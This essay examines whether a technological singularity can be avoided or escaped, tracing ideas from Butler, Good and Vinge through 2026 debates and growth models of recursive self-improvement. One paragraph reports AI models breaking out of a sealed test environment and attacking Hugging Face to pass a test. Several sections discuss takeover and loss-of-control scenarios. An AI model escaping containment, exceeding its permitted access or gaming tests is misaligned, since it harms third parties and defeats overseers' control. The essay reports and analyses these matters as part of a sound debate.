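# Can a Technological Singularity Be Avoided or Escaped?

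## What is a singularity, and what would avoiding or escaping it mean?

A technological singularity is a point at which intelligence greater than human drives change beyond what unaugmented people can predict or steer. "Unaugmented" means without implants, genetic changes or any close coupling to a machine that raises a person's abilities, which in practice describes nearly everyone alive. Most people who discuss the subject now assume that the greater intelligence will be a computer program, but it could also be a network, an altered human brain or a mixture of person and machine. Mathematicians and science-fiction writers developed the idea between the 1950s and the 1990s. In 2026 the heads of several technology companies announced that the Singularity had begun, and a number of researchers said it had not.

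Avoiding a singularity means that it never comes, or that it comes slowly enough for people to stay in control. Escaping one means that it does come, but people either keep pace with it or live beyond its reach. People hoped for both outcomes before the word "singularity" was used for this idea.

### From Butler to Vinge

In Samuel Butler's novel *Erewhon* (1872), a traveller finds a remote country that once had better machines than Victorian England but got rid of them. A learned professor had persuaded the inhabitants that machines would eventually supplant the human race. He was frightened by how fast machines were changing, far faster than animals or plants ever had, rather than by any existing machine. The Erewhonians fought a civil war over this, destroyed every machine invented in the previous 271 years and forbade further invention. A second Erewhonian writer replies that a machine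 is only an extra limb, so better machines just make people better equipped and are nothing to fear. The book is a satire, and Butler does not say how seriously he takes either man.

The word "singularity" entered the subject in 1958, when the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam published a tribute to his late colleague John von Neumann. Ulam recalled a conversation about the accelerating progress of technology, which seemed to be "approaching some essential singularity in the history of the race", after which human affairs as we know them could not go on. In mathematics, a quantity that doubles once a year grows exponentially but is finite at every date. If the first doubling takes a year and each one after it takes half as long as the one before, infinitely many doublings fit into two years. The curve then has a singularity at the end of the second year, where it has no value. The metaphor borrows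 the idea that the rule describing the curve up to that point gives no guidance beyond it, though nobody expects a real technology to reach infinity.

The statistician I. J. Good described a mechanism in 1965. He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one "that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Since designing machines is an intellectual activity, such a machine could design better machines than people can, and those could design better ones still. Good called the result an intelligence explosion and thought it would leave human intelligence far behind. He wrote that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people need to make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to control it. He also thought it more likely than not that someone would build one within the twentieth century, but no one did.

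Vinge (1993), in *Technological Singularity*, combined the two ideas. Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and novelist, had used the word in a magazine piece ten years earlier, and he read this essay at a symposium sponsored by NASA. He quotes both Ulam and Good, but disagrees in part with von Neumann and with Good. He thinks von Neumann had ordinary progress in mind. For Vinge, the creation of superhuman intellect is the essence of the singularity, and without it people would merely get more technical riches than they could absorb. He holds that Good saw the runaway but did not pursue its unpleasant consequence, that such a machine would no more be our tool than we are the tools of rabbits or chimpanzees.

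Vinge listed four routes to greater-than-human intelligence:

- computers that are "awake" and superhumanly intelligent;
- large computer networks that, together with their users, wake up as a single superhuman entity;
- interfaces between people and computers so intimate that the users themselves count as superhumanly intelligent;
- biological improvement of the human intellect.

The first three depend on computer hardware, whose steady progress led him to expect the event within thirty years. Enthusiasts had been making similar predictions for about thirty years, so he gave specific dates, saying he would be surprised if it happened before 2005 or after 2030. As of December 2026, four years of that window remain.

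The futurist Ray Kurzweil also spread the term, in *The Singularity Is Near* (2005). *Sam Altman thinks the singularity is already here* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that he predicted human-level AI by around 2029 and that humans and computers would essentially merge by around 2045. That merger changes the question a good deal, because people would join the Singularity instead of having it happen to them unaugmented, as in Vinge's account.

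### Two events and five responses

Good and Vinge each describe two events as if they were one. In the first, machines or amplified people surpass the ability of unaugmented humans. In the second, they build more capable successors, which do the same in turn (recursive self-improvement), and each step comes faster than the last. Neither man gave a rate. Good wrote that the second event would "unquestionably" follow from the first. Vinge wrote that there "seems no reason" why progress would not include making still more intelligent entities on a shorter time scale.

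Yet either event could happen without the other. Suppose a machine designs machines better than any engineer does, but each improvement takes ten times as much work as the last. People would no longer be the best designers, but there would be no explosion. Or suppose a machine is superb at designing AI systems and mediocre at everything else. Good's argument requires only that skill, so a runaway could begin with a machine that falls well short of his definition. This gives people who want to avoid the Singularity two points at which to try to stop it.

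The first possibility is that a singularity never happens, which Vinge took seriously. He reports that most participants at an August 1992 workshop agreed with the roboticist Hans Moravec that hardware as powerful as the brain was ten to forty years away. A minority suspected that single neurons do far more computing than is generally believed, in which case the machines of 1992 might have been ten orders of magnitude short of the brain's power. If that minority was right, or if philosophical critics of machine minds such as John Searle were, Vinge expected hardware to level off early in the 2000s because nobody would manage to automate the design work. The world would have very powerful computers, but none would ever develop a mind. He thought people would probably see that as a golden age, and also as the end of progress.

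Prevention, the course taken in Erewhon, means deciding not to build a technology that people could build, a choice known as relinquishment. Vinge argued that such a decision could not hold, because anyone who forbids an advance just leaves a competitor to make it. A milder course is to slow development so that safety work and institutions can keep up, or to cap it at some level, for example by limiting the computation anyone may use to train a model. Slowing or capping development may still let machines surpass people in particular skills, but it aims to keep a singularity from following, or at least from following quickly.

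In the remaining two responses, the change still happens. People might keep up through intelligence amplification, which means raising human ability with tools, brain interfaces, drugs or genetics. But Vinge's third and fourth routes to the Singularity are themselves forms of amplification. If a few thousand people gained superhuman abilities, they would have kept up, but everyone else would still face a greater intelligence. Vinge had hoped this path would be clearly safer than building machine minds, but he ended by calling the individual version "a rather sinister elite".

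Finally, individuals or communities might stay outside the singularity, unaltered. In the kindest future Vinge could imagine, unaltered people are treated well and perhaps even appear to be in charge. Their escape would last only as long as someone more powerful allowed it.

### Machines and unaided people in December 2026

How much of this is still open depends on how far the first event has progressed, and in some kinds of work it has already progressed far.

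METR, an organisation that measures the abilities of AI systems, estimates a model's "time horizon", which is the length of task the model completes half the time, measured in the hours a skilled person would need. In May 2026 The Decoder, in *Anthropic co-founder maps out how recursive AI improvement could outpace the humans*, put the figure at roughly twelve hours for the best models, up from about thirty seconds for GPT-3.5, the model behind the first ChatGPT. The twelve hours are the person's working time, not how long the model can work unattended, and a model that fails half the time needs supervision. The figure is probably too low by now, since in November the AI commentator Zvi, in *AI #195*, listed newer flagship models from both Anthropic and OpenAI.

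Anthropic compares its models more directly with human researchers by asking the models to make a small language model's training program run as fast as possible on ordinary processors. A human researcher needs four to eight hours to make the program four times faster. Opus 4 made it 2.9 times faster on average in May 2025, and by April 2026 the average had risen to 52 times. The Decoder reports these figures from an essay by Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark. They are the company's own results on its own test, which covers a narrow task with a clear score. The same essay reports that the best AI system scored about half as high as human teams on PostTrainBench, which tests how well AI systems can turn a raw language model into a useful assistant.

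Mathematics has moved furthest since. The journalist Jeremy Kahn (2026) reports in *Welcome to the singularity* that in October 2026 OpenAI posted 722 papers, written by an unreleased model, on more than 370 unsolved problems, some of them famous. Mathematicians expect to need months and perhaps years to check the proofs. Until then, the papers are better evidence of how fast a machine can produce mathematics than of how much of it is right. An announcement in November warrants even more caution. *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow*, published by Common Dreams, reports that Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, said he believed he had found a proof of the Riemann Hypothesis while working with the company's Claude models. Nobody had verified it when the article appeared.

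The most obvious weakness of current models is that they don't retain what they learn on the job the way a person does. They start each new session with only their original training and any notes someone gives them. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, quoted in The Week's *Have we reached the AI singularity?*, compares using them to working with a brilliant and very well-educated recruit for whom it is "always their first day at the job".

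Machines have surpassed unaided people at some intellectual work, but not at other work that most adults find easy. Good's threshold was surpassing people at all intellectual work, so by that standard the first event is incomplete.

### Has it begun?

Several prominent people nevertheless say that the Singularity is under way. Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, said "We're now, like, in the singularity" in an episode of the podcast *Relentless* released on 25 July 2026. His June 2025 essay, *The Gentle Singularity*, had already said that humanity was "past the event horizon", the boundary of a black hole from which nothing returns. But the essay describes a mild singularity that happens "bit by bit", along a smooth exponential curve that always looks vertical ahead and flat behind, while people go on loving their families and swimming in lakes. He named no tipping point on the podcast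 either, according to The Indian Express article *Sam Altman says humanity already in the singularity, warns of AI authoritarianism*.

This is quite different from Vinge's view. An exponential curve has no singular point, so no date on it stands out. Vinge expected the event to happen faster than any previous technical revolution and quite possibly to surprise the researchers who set it off. When he tried to picture the world a month or two afterwards, or a day or two, he could compare it only to the rise of humankind.

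Clark (2026) made the most careful version of the claim in a lecture at the International Monetary Fund's meeting in Bangkok on 17 October 2026, published two days later in *Import AI 477*. He describes the singularity as AI speeding up scientific and technical progress so drastically that people find it hard to keep up, and he says that 2026 brought convincing evidence that it has started. He cites AI work at the frontier of science, where AI systems have proposed solutions to old mathematical problems, designed viruses from scratch and operated laboratory equipment remotely. He quotes Vinge, but his definition is closer to what Vinge took von Neumann to mean, a sense that Vinge deliberately set aside. Clark also cannot have meant that machines now build their successors unaided, because in May he had put the chance of that at 30 percent by 2027 and about 60 percent by the end of 2028.

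Others use the term differently. Patrick and John Collison, the founders of the payments company Stripe, told investors in August that the world had entered the singularity "as of January 1st", though they conceded that the term was fuzzy. Kahn reports that Stripe saw the change in its own numbers. Incorporations through its service for new companies had more than doubled, and new sign-ups were up 50 percent on the year. Those figures suggest a remarkable year for small firms, but they don't measure whether any intelligence exceeds human intelligence. Elon Musk made the same claim in January and again in July, while Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind has said only that we are in "the foothills".

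News reports then added their own meanings. ABC News, in *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman claims AI singularity has arrived* (2026), took Altman's use of "singularity" to mean that AI can now improve itself. Reuters, in an account of the Bangkok lecture that appears in Report's *AI rapidly improving, could vastly boost US GDP, Anthropic's Clark tells policymakers* (2026), took Clark's use of it to mean AI development outpacing human control. Clark defines it differently in his own text.

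In *Sorry, Sam and Elon, we have not reached the Singularity*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus complained that, as far as he knew, none of the executives had defined the term, so he checked the available definitions himself. He argued that humans have not merged with computers, and that growth has not escaped human control because people could still switch the systems off and mainly decline to out of greed. To test Good's definition, he used ten tasks from a bet he had made with the policy researcher Miles Brundage, all of which a machine as good as the best humans should be able to do. He counted no more than two that current AI can do. Marcus is a party to the bet, and he made the count himself before OpenAI's mathematics papers came out. Even so, a generous recount would have to find several more tasks that AI can do before Good's definition was close to being met.

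Kai Riemer and Peter (2026), in *Sam Altman says we're 'in the singularity' with AI*, object to measuring humans and AI on a single scale. The Week quotes the two University of Sydney professors as saying that there is "no single ladder that humans and machines are climbing", since AI far exceeds people at some tasks and is hopeless at others that any child can do. If they are right, there may never be a single moment when AI becomes "greater than human". Runaway improvement could still happen, because it only requires AI to be good at the tasks involved in building better AI.

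Much of the July argument was about one incident. Days before Altman's remark, OpenAI disclosed that two of its models had broken out of a sealed test environment, reached the internet and attacked the AI platform Hugging Face, looking for material that would help them pass the test. The analyst Brian Jackson acknowledged to Quiroz-Gutierrez that escape and loss of control would be part of a singularity. The other part, he said, would be an AI that set its own goals and could sustain itself, but these models were pursuing a task people had given them until OpenAI shut them down.

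By the definition that opened this section, the Singularity has not happened, because people still set the goals and can still stop the machines. Bostrom gives a reason for caution, which is that someone who falls into a large black hole notices nothing at the event horizon. Similarly, people's ability to switch off the systems of 2026 is weak evidence about whether they have already committed themselves to building systems they cannot stop. The definition also determines which responses remain. If the Singularity is the gradual change that Altman describes, people can no longer avoid it, though living through it may require little of anyone. They may still have time to prevent it if it is the break that Vinge described, but they also have much more to lose if they fail.

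## Why would a greater intelligence change the position of everyone else?

Being worse than a machine at some kinds of work has so far cost people little of their control over it. Vinge, Good and many later writers thought this would change once the gap became wide and general enough. Their argument has four steps:

1. Humans have power over other animals because they are more intelligent. They are weaker than gorillas and far less numerous than ants.
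2. The advantage is relative. Chimpanzees did not become any less clever when humans appeared, but their future came to depend on what humans did.
3. A machine, or a person with artificially raised abilities, could become far more intelligent than unaugmented people.
4. Whoever had that advantage would then set the terms on which everyone else lived.

None of this requires malice. A city that floods a valley to make a reservoir has no quarrel with the animals that live there.

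### Faster minds and better minds

Vinge explained the human advantage by comparing foresight with natural selection. When a climate turns cold, a species adapts over many generations as individuals with thicker coats survive and the others freeze. A person can picture the winter beforehand and sew a coat. Because people can test ideas in their heads, Vinge thought, they solve many problems thousands of times faster than natural selection could. He expected machines that ran such tests even faster to open a gap as wide as the one between humans and the lower animals.

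Vinge uses "weak superhumanity" to mean a mind like a human one that runs faster. In his example, it runs a million times faster than the people around it, so it would have about 2,740 years of thought in one of their days, and a ten-minute phone call would last nineteen years for it. Vinge guessed that such a mind would burn out within a few weeks of outside time, but it would experience three weeks as more than 57,000 years. He chose the figure of a million to argue that nobody could keep such a mind locked up, not as a forecast.

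"Strong superhumanity" is a different quality of thought, which speed alone would not produce. Vinge doubts that a dog's mind running very fast would gain any human insight, even after a thousand years of a dog's experience. He admits he cannot say precisely what strong superhumanity would be like.

The difference between thinking faster and thinking better may matter less to everyone else than to the mind in question. In a mailing-list debate about his idea, Vinge remarked that copying human brains into computers and speeding up the copies would give only weak superhumanity (Finney, Hanson and colleagues, 1998). The copies would not become much greater within themselves, but to the outside world they would still be superhuman in a way. The argument about power depends on the outside view. An army whose planners had 2,740 years to think about each day's fighting could win even if its opponents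 could understand every idea the planners had.

The economist Robin Hanson organised the debate. In *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept*, he recounts that he invited 34 people to comment, 13 did, and he then opened the discussion to anyone. He doubted that faster processors mean faster progress. In the exchange that Finney and colleagues preserve, he points out that progress sped up greatly over the last hundred thousand years while the human brain ran at the same speed, and that the rate of progress hardly rose when computers became enormously faster within a century. Hal Finney, a programmer, answered that the world's computing power might still be too small to contribute significantly.

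Finney's answer seems right but incomplete. As long as people do most of the thinking, a faster computer speeds up only the work they hand to it, so Hanson's history is better evidence about computers as tools than about computers that replace their users. In a post entitled *Singularity*, Hanson granted that superhuman AI may well appear if our descendants keep improving their technology for another billion years. He objected to Vinge's claim that it would come within decades and transform the world within a few years of arriving.

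### Gorillas, cockroaches and rivals

The best-known image for this argument comes from the computer scientist Stuart Russell's book *Human Compatible* (2019). The ancestors of today's gorillas accidentally gave rise to the line that led to humans, and gorillas now have no future beyond what humans allow them. Russell uses "gorilla problem" for the question of whether people could keep their supremacy and autonomy in a world that contained much more intelligent machines. His version adds that the weaker party produced the stronger one. It also shows that the stronger party can gain this power with little conflict. Humans never set out to rule gorillas, but the gorillas' numbers fell as people cleared forest for farms and hunted for meat.

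The comparison with gorillas is selective, though, because other animals have done well alongside people. Finney noted in 1998 that lice, fleas and cockroaches have thrived around humans without understanding them. A butterfly knows only that a human is large and best avoided, and that serves it reasonably well. The physicist Michael Nielsen, another of Hanson's commentators, observed that humans and bacteria both have good claims to be the dominant species on Earth, and Vinge agreed that humans do not dominate bacteria.

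So the first step is too simple. Intelligence has given humans control over animals that are large, breed slowly and live on land that humans want, but much less control over animals that are small, numerous and quick to breed. Unfortunately, people are large and slow to breed, as gorillas are. They also need farmland, fresh water and energy, and a population of machines might have its own uses for at least the land and the energy.

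Russell compares one species with another. Bostrom, in *Superintelligence* (2014), also considered rivals of the same kind, such as two AI projects or two states. He called a lead large enough to let its holder dominate all rivals a "decisive strategic advantage". This fills a gap in the four steps, which don't specify how many superior intelligences there would be. If a dozen had similar abilities, each would limit the others, though unaugmented people might have little say in any bargain they struck. If one got far enough ahead, it could stop the rest from catching up, and everyone's future would depend on its goals. The same would be true of a human being who owned an obedient machine, or of a small group of augmented people.

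The size of the lead needed to dominate depends on what its holder can do before the others catch up. The United States had the only atomic bombs from 1945 to 1949, but the Soviet Union still built its own. Anders Sandberg, who also wrote a comment for Hanson, cited nuclear weapons as a technology that people expected to give its first owner unlimited power but that didn't. He argued that an owner can dominate only if it is far enough ahead to detect and prevent every competing project and is willing to use the technology that way.

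Leads in AI are shorter than four years. The computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan estimate in *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (Knight Institute, May 2026) that adversaries, especially states, can match the most capable models within months. A few months would rarely be decisive among human planners, but at Vinge's million-fold speed, one month would give the leader about 82,000 years to think. No current system runs that fast, but the example shows why a short lead is reassuring only if the leader cannot use it to pull further ahead. That depends on whether AI systems are capable of runaway self-improvement.

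### Is it intelligence that gives power?

Narayanan and Kapoor, the best-known critics of this line of reasoning, put AI in the same class as electricity and the internet, which transformed the world without becoming anything like a separate species (*AI as Normal Technology*, 2025). In a passage quoted by Wladawsky-Berger (2025), they call "intelligence" and "superintelligence" slippery concepts and replace them with capability, which is what a system can do on a task, and power, which is how far it can change the world around it. A very capable system could have little power if people gave it no money, authority or access to equipment.

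In *The mistake of conflating intelligence and power*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2026) describes running into the same difficulty when he defined intelligence in conversation as the ability to achieve one's goals across a wide range of domains. The other person asked whether that made Donald Trump the most intelligent person in the world, followed by Xi Jinping and Vladimir Putin. Patel grants that they are competent and clever, but they aren't what anyone pictures when they think of a superintelligence. A president commands an army because of the office, and millions of other people go along with it.

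Among humans, then, intelligence and power are only weakly correlated. A reply to the essay *Against intelligence* accepts that a superintelligence would not be omnipotent, but argues that a correlation that is weak among humans need not be weak for something far outside the human range. The statistical point is fair. Height is a poor guide to who scores most among professional basketball players because nearly all of them are tall, but an average adult on the same court would hardly score at all. This doesn't mean that a machine would gain power automatically. It would start without an office or an army, and would have to obtain power through persuasion, money or force, or be given it by people.

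Kapoor and Narayanan think people can keep all of those routes narrow. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, published in September 2025, they write that many of the limits on AI's power "are (and should be) external to those systems", so a system can't remove them by improving its own design. A new capability has to pass through several stages before it changes much. Narayanan's slides use language models as an example. The models are a capability, a code editor built on them is a product, early adopters use the editor to make simple apps, and people only later adapt their habits and organisations to what has become possible. Each stage has its own speed limit. American air traffic control, for example, still depends on mid-twentieth-century technology, although the drawbacks of the delay are obvious.

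Some of their evidence is weaker than it looks. *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* reports that nearly a year after OpenAI released its "thinking" models, which reason at length before answering, fewer than 1 percent of ChatGPT users chose one on any given day. But it also reports that use rose dramatically once GPT-5 began switching to such a model automatically. A change in the product removed that barrier without users having to learn anything. The figures for medicine are more persuasive, though now old. In 2024, about 12 percent of American doctors said they asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis, compared with 11 percent the year before.

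Their forecast for jobs and growth had held up by the spring of 2026. In *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate* (2026), the journalist Derek Thompson compared their view with those of AI's enthusiasts and doomsayers, and agreed with theirs on the labour market. According to the Knight Institute essay, he cited average growth, unemployment below 5 percent, and rising employment and wages even in jobs that had seemed vulnerable. He disagreed with them about danger, and they concede part of his case. An attacker doesn't have to retrain a workforce or satisfy a regulator before doing harm, so slow adoption doesn't protect against attacks that use AI.

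They answer that defenders can use the same tools. Programs that look for weaknesses in software, for instance by feeding it random input until it breaks, have outperformed people for years, and anyone can download them. According to the Knight Institute essay, these programs ended up strengthening security, partly because defenders have better access to their own systems. The essay also notes that for a time in the internet's early years, fifteen-year-olds could bring down the largest shopping sites. A society can recover from that, but it is harder to say whether it could recover from a first attack by something much more capable, and the history of software cannot settle the question.

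*A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* also replies to the second of the four steps. It argues that human ability comes mostly from our mastery of tools and very little from our biology. Since AI is one of those tools, better AI makes people more capable too, and the gap need not widen. The paper therefore predicts that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained people, particularly teams with simple software, at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections, or at persuading people to act against their own interests. Events could refute either prediction. If the second is wrong, persuasion would be an obvious way for a machine without a body or an official position to gain power.

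*AI is not normal technology* disputes both predictions, though it grants that Narayanan and Kapoor are probably closer to right than wrong on whether the labour market will be unrecognisable in 2035. *Is "AI as Normal Technology" a misnomer?* discusses an interview in which Narayanan seemed to describe AI systems as oracles to which human chief executives could leave most or all of their big decisions. An executive who always follows the oracle keeps her title and still signs the decisions, but whether she keeps her power depends on whether she could tell a bad answer from a good one and whether her company could survive if she stopped asking.

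Narayanan and Kapoor have good evidence that capability does not turn into power by itself, but less evidence that people will keep withholding power from a very capable system when granting it would be profitable. Their phrase "and should be" is a recommendation that people can ignore. In a footnote to *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, they acknowledge that they are more likely to be wrong if anyone achieves recursive self-improvement.

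### What thinking cannot do

The psychologist Steven Pinker attacks a different part of the argument in *Enlightenment Now* (2018). He writes that knowledge comes from proposing explanations and testing them against reality, and that running an algorithm faster is no substitute. Kevin Kelly, the founding executive editor of *Wired*, uses the word "thinkism" for the belief that only a shortage of thought holds progress back. The New Atlantis lists five of his claims about AI, including that intelligence is only one factor in progress and that it has no single dimension. The second claim resembles Riemer and Peter's objection to a single ladder.

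Kelly's point about dimensions does little to weaken the argument. *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* discusses the philosopher Susan Schneider's category of "savant" AI, which is superhuman in some applications and far below people in others. A savant that excelled at code-breaking, weapons design and persuasion could have power over people even if it were hopeless at everything else.

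The point about experiments is more serious, and the philosopher Max More had already made it in his comment for Hanson. He wrote that a very fast human-like mind would still have to run experiments and wait for the results, and would need money and the cooperation of slower people. Suppose a new drug takes ten years to develop, five spent on thinking and five on waiting for cells to grow and patients to respond. A mind that thinks a million times faster would finish the thinking in under three minutes, but the drug would still take five years, half the original time.

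More thinking might also shorten the wait for experiments. A better scientist chooses more informative experiments, simulates some of them and runs others side by side. Some kinds of power need little laboratory work, because software, financial markets and people in conversation all respond within seconds. But even if the gain were only two-fold, rivals would have to wait for their experiments too. A state that developed every weapon in half the time its neighbours took would soon be in a strong position.

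So Pinker, Kelly and More have a good case against Vinge's picture of a world transformed almost at once. *The Power of Intelligence* likewise questions the common assumption that a superintelligence would have practically unbounded power, since the laws of physics would limit it even if it had unlimited computation. But the four steps require only that it have a lead over everyone else.

### Companies, states and trade

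Companies and governments already outthink any individual. Damien Sullivan, in the posts of Finney and colleagues, had heard that no one person fully understands a Boeing 747 or Microsoft Excel. A chief executive with an ordinary mind makes decisions based on more preparatory work than any one person could do. Sullivan concluded that, as far as superhuman accomplishments go, the Singularity has already happened, through language, money, writing and law. Vinge recalled that an audience member at a 1982 conference had thought much the same and had placed the Singularity centuries in the past.

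If Sullivan is right, people have lived alongside superior intelligences for a long time, often quite well. But states set the terms for individuals, taxing, imprisoning and sometimes conscripting them, much as the fourth step predicts. Individuals have some protection because the state consists of people, who can refuse an order, leak a document or go on strike, and who take twenty years to raise and train. Once one copy of a computer program can do a job, its owner can immediately run as many more as the hardware allows, and if the first copy obeys an order that a human official would refuse, the rest will probably obey it too.

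Trade offers another reason for hope. Sandberg pointed out in 1998 that even a very advanced group gains by trading with a less advanced one, if each specialises. Economists call this comparative advantage. Suppose a machine can write 100 contracts or cook 20 meals in an hour, and a person can write one contract or cook one meal. The machine gives up five contracts for every meal it cooks, while the person gives up only one. If the person cooks and sells each meal for three contracts, both gain, even though the machine is better at both jobs.

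The result is sound, but it doesn't guarantee a living wage. Nobody will pay a cook more for a meal than it would cost to have a machine prepare it. If machine time costs a dollar an hour and anyone can buy unlimited amounts, cooking a meal is worth five cents, and a person who cooks one meal an hour earns five cents an hour. That buys five contracts, four more than the cook could have written alone, so the cook still gains by trading. But the cook also needs housing and food, and the machines' owners can bid for the same land and energy. While machines are scarce, their time is expensive and human work keeps much of its value, but each cheap copy lowers both the price of machine time and the value of human work. Vinge expected the approach of the Singularity to finally bring "true technological unemployment".

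Trade gives people even less assurance of political power. Rulers have had to bargain with their subjects partly because they needed them as workers, taxpayers and soldiers. Machines could do the work and the fighting instead. Vinge repeats a remark by the nanotechnology theorist Eric Drexler that governments with such capable technology might decide they no longer need citizens.

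## Does passing human ability lead to runaway improvement?

If runaway improvement fails by itself, nobody needs to prevent it. Machines might still pass people, but people would have time to adjust between generations of machines. Good was sure an intelligence explosion would follow, but he didn't ask how much better each generation would be at designing the next, which decides whether improvement speeds up or peters out.

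### From human level to far beyond it

The philosopher David Chalmers turned Good's few sentences into an argument with explicit premises. In *The Singularity*, Chalmers (2010) uses "AI" to mean a machine at least as intelligent as an average human, "AI+" to mean one more intelligent than any human, and "AI++" to mean one as far beyond the most intelligent human as that person is beyond a mouse. He argues that there will be AI, that if there is AI, there will soon be AI+, and that if there is AI+, there will soon be AI++. He allows centuries for AI to arrive and decades for each later step, so his argument doesn't depend on Vinge's transformation within days or months.

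For the first step, Chalmers points out that the brain appears to be a machine, which people could eventually simulate, and that evolution produced human intelligence without foresight. The second step depends on how people build the first AI, because refining some methods doesn't produce greater intelligence. He remarks that better sex doesn't produce babies who are geniuses, and a more exact simulation of a brain is no cleverer than the brain. But engineers can nearly always improve a program or a learning algorithm, so an AI built that way would soon have a more intelligent successor.

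The third step depends on what Chalmers calls the proportionality thesis, that an increase in intelligence always brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. If each generation is 10 percent more intelligent than the one that designed it, intelligence grows more than a hundredfold after 49 generations. But if the gain halves each time, from 10 percent to 5 and then to 2.5, intelligence never rises more than 22 percent above its starting point, so there is no explosion even though every machine improves on its designer.

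Chalmers calls such diminishing returns the most serious of three "structural obstacles". The other two are that intelligence may have a ceiling not far above the human level, and that people may not be clever enough to start the process. He thinks it would be surprising if evolution had stopped just short of a ceiling. He also lists a "correlation obstacle", in which machines get better at programming without getting much better at science, war or diplomacy.

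Chalmers uses "defeater" for anything that stops people or machines from using an ability they do have. Situational defeaters include wars, accidents and shortages of energy or money. Motivational defeaters are decisions not to go on. People might impose a waiting period between generations of machines, for example, or a machine might conclude that a successor would not be in its interests. Chalmers thinks motivational defeaters are the most likely to prevent an intelligence explosion. If he is right, people who want to avoid one should not rely on natural limits to prevent it.

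In *The Singularity: A Reply*, Chalmers retells a parody of the intelligence explosion argument that a teacher in an audience at Berkeley offered him. A superteacher is better than any existing teacher at all teaching. Training teachers is a kind of teaching, so a superteacher could train even better teachers, and a "teaching explosion" would follow, which nobody expects. Chalmers answers that a teacher who is 10 percent better may not produce pupils who are 10 percent better, and that the capacity of the human brain limits what any pupil can learn. AI design may differ in both respects, but someone has to show that it does. Chalmers was disappointed that none of the 26 commentaries on his article had concentrated on the proportionality thesis, since he thought the prospects for a singularity might largely depend on it.

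### A model of the feedback

Economists have since replaced intelligence in the thesis with something they can try to measure. They use software efficiency, S, which is how much AI systems can accomplish with a fixed amount of computing hardware. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) illustrates gains in S with GPT-2, a language model from 2019. By 2026, better algorithms had cut the computation needed to match one measure of GPT-2's performance by a factor of 700.

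A common model of how S grows is

dS/dt = k · R^λ · S^(1−β)

Here R is research input and k is a constant that sets the pace. If λ is 1, doubling research at any moment doubles the rate of progress, while a lower λ means that researchers partly duplicate each other's work. The higher β is, the more quickly ideas get harder to find. With a constant research staff, the percentage growth rate of S falls over time if β is above zero.

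Now suppose AI systems on a fixed stock of hardware do all the research. When software efficiency doubles, the same hardware does twice as much research, so R is proportional to S. Substituting S for R makes growth in S proportional to S^(1+λ−β), so the percentage growth rate is proportional to S^(λ−β). That rate rises with S if λ is greater than β, or equivalently if r = λ/β is greater than 1. This r, the returns to research, is also the number of times software efficiency doubles when cumulative research input doubles.

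Taking λ as 1, and supposing that the first doubling of efficiency takes a year, the model gives these results:

| r | Time each doubling takes, compared with the one before | Time for ten doublings |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 times as long | 1,023 years |
| 1 | the same | 10 years |
| 1.07 | 0.96 times as long | 8.2 years |
| 2 | 0.71 times as long | 3.3 years |

Ten doublings make software about a thousand times more efficient. At r = 2, the infinite series of doublings would end within 3.4 years, although physical limits would stop it before then. At r = 0.5, each doubling takes twice as long as the last. Every row of the table assumes that AI systems do all the research, so a company could automate its research completely and still see progress slow down. The table includes r = 1.07 because it is close to some recent estimates. An r just above 1 eventually leads to an explosion, but for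 years it would be hard to distinguish from ordinary steady growth.

### Thorstad's case against the hypothesis

In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, the philosopher David Thorstad (2022) takes up the point that Chalmers's commentators had neglected. He grants for the sake of argument that machines may approach human intelligence, but denies that their intelligence would then grow at an accelerating rate for long enough to leave people far behind.

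Thorstad first argues that Chalmers gave little evidence for the proportionality thesis. Chalmers had observed that a fairly small difference in design ability allowed Alan Turing to design a computer when an average person could design nothing important. Thorstad replies that this example comes from a single, favourable moment, when easy discoveries in computing still remained. He adds that it confuses intelligence with the ability to design intelligent systems. Many of Turing's contemporaries may have been more intelligent than he was without being able to design a computer, and it is far from obvious that Turing's machines could design anything at all. These criticisms seem right, and they leave the thesis with almost no support from history.

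Thorstad's own evidence is that good ideas become harder to find. American regulators approved more than forty new drugs per billion dollars of research in the 1950s, but fewer than one per billion in the 2000s. Chipmakers doubled the number of transistors on a chip about every two years between 1971 and 2014, but by the end each doubling took eighteen times as much research effort. He compares research to fishing in a pond without restocking it, where the easy fish are caught first. Machines that took over the research would also find each advance harder than the last.

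No published reply that names Thorstad has shaped this debate, but the growth model can be used to answer him. The model already includes the decline in research productivity he describes, which β measures. Whether improvement runs away depends on whether results grow faster than the effort behind them. In Thorstad's own example, chips, transistor counts doubled every two years for 43 years, or about 21 times, while research effort rose eighteen-fold, or just over four doublings. When growth is steady, r is the ratio of the two, so r for chips was about five. If chips had done their own design research, and doubling the transistors had doubled the research, progress would have accelerated despite falling productivity. Software may have much lower returns, but r for chips was well above 1 even as ideas got harder to find.

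He also argues that intelligence grows much more slowly than the computing power behind it. Exponential increases in computing brought only linear gains in chess and Go ratings and in weather prediction. The best chips had 3,500 transistors in 1972 and 114 billion in 2022, and it would be odd to call computers 33 million times more intelligent. But much of this depends on the choice of scale. Chess ratings are logarithmic, so every extra 400 points multiplies a player's expected odds by ten, and a steady rise in rating is an exponential rise in those odds. Chalmers had warned that an argument that works on one scale of intelligence will almost certainly fail on some other scale, such as its logarithm. The growth model avoids this problem by measuring research done, which feeds back into the next improvement.

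Thorstad also sets a high standard for an explosion. He notes that if intelligence doubled every two years, it would take twenty years to grow a thousandfold, and he considers such growth often too slow to count. He may be right, but twenty years is about half a working life, and that pace would alarm anyone worried about keeping control.

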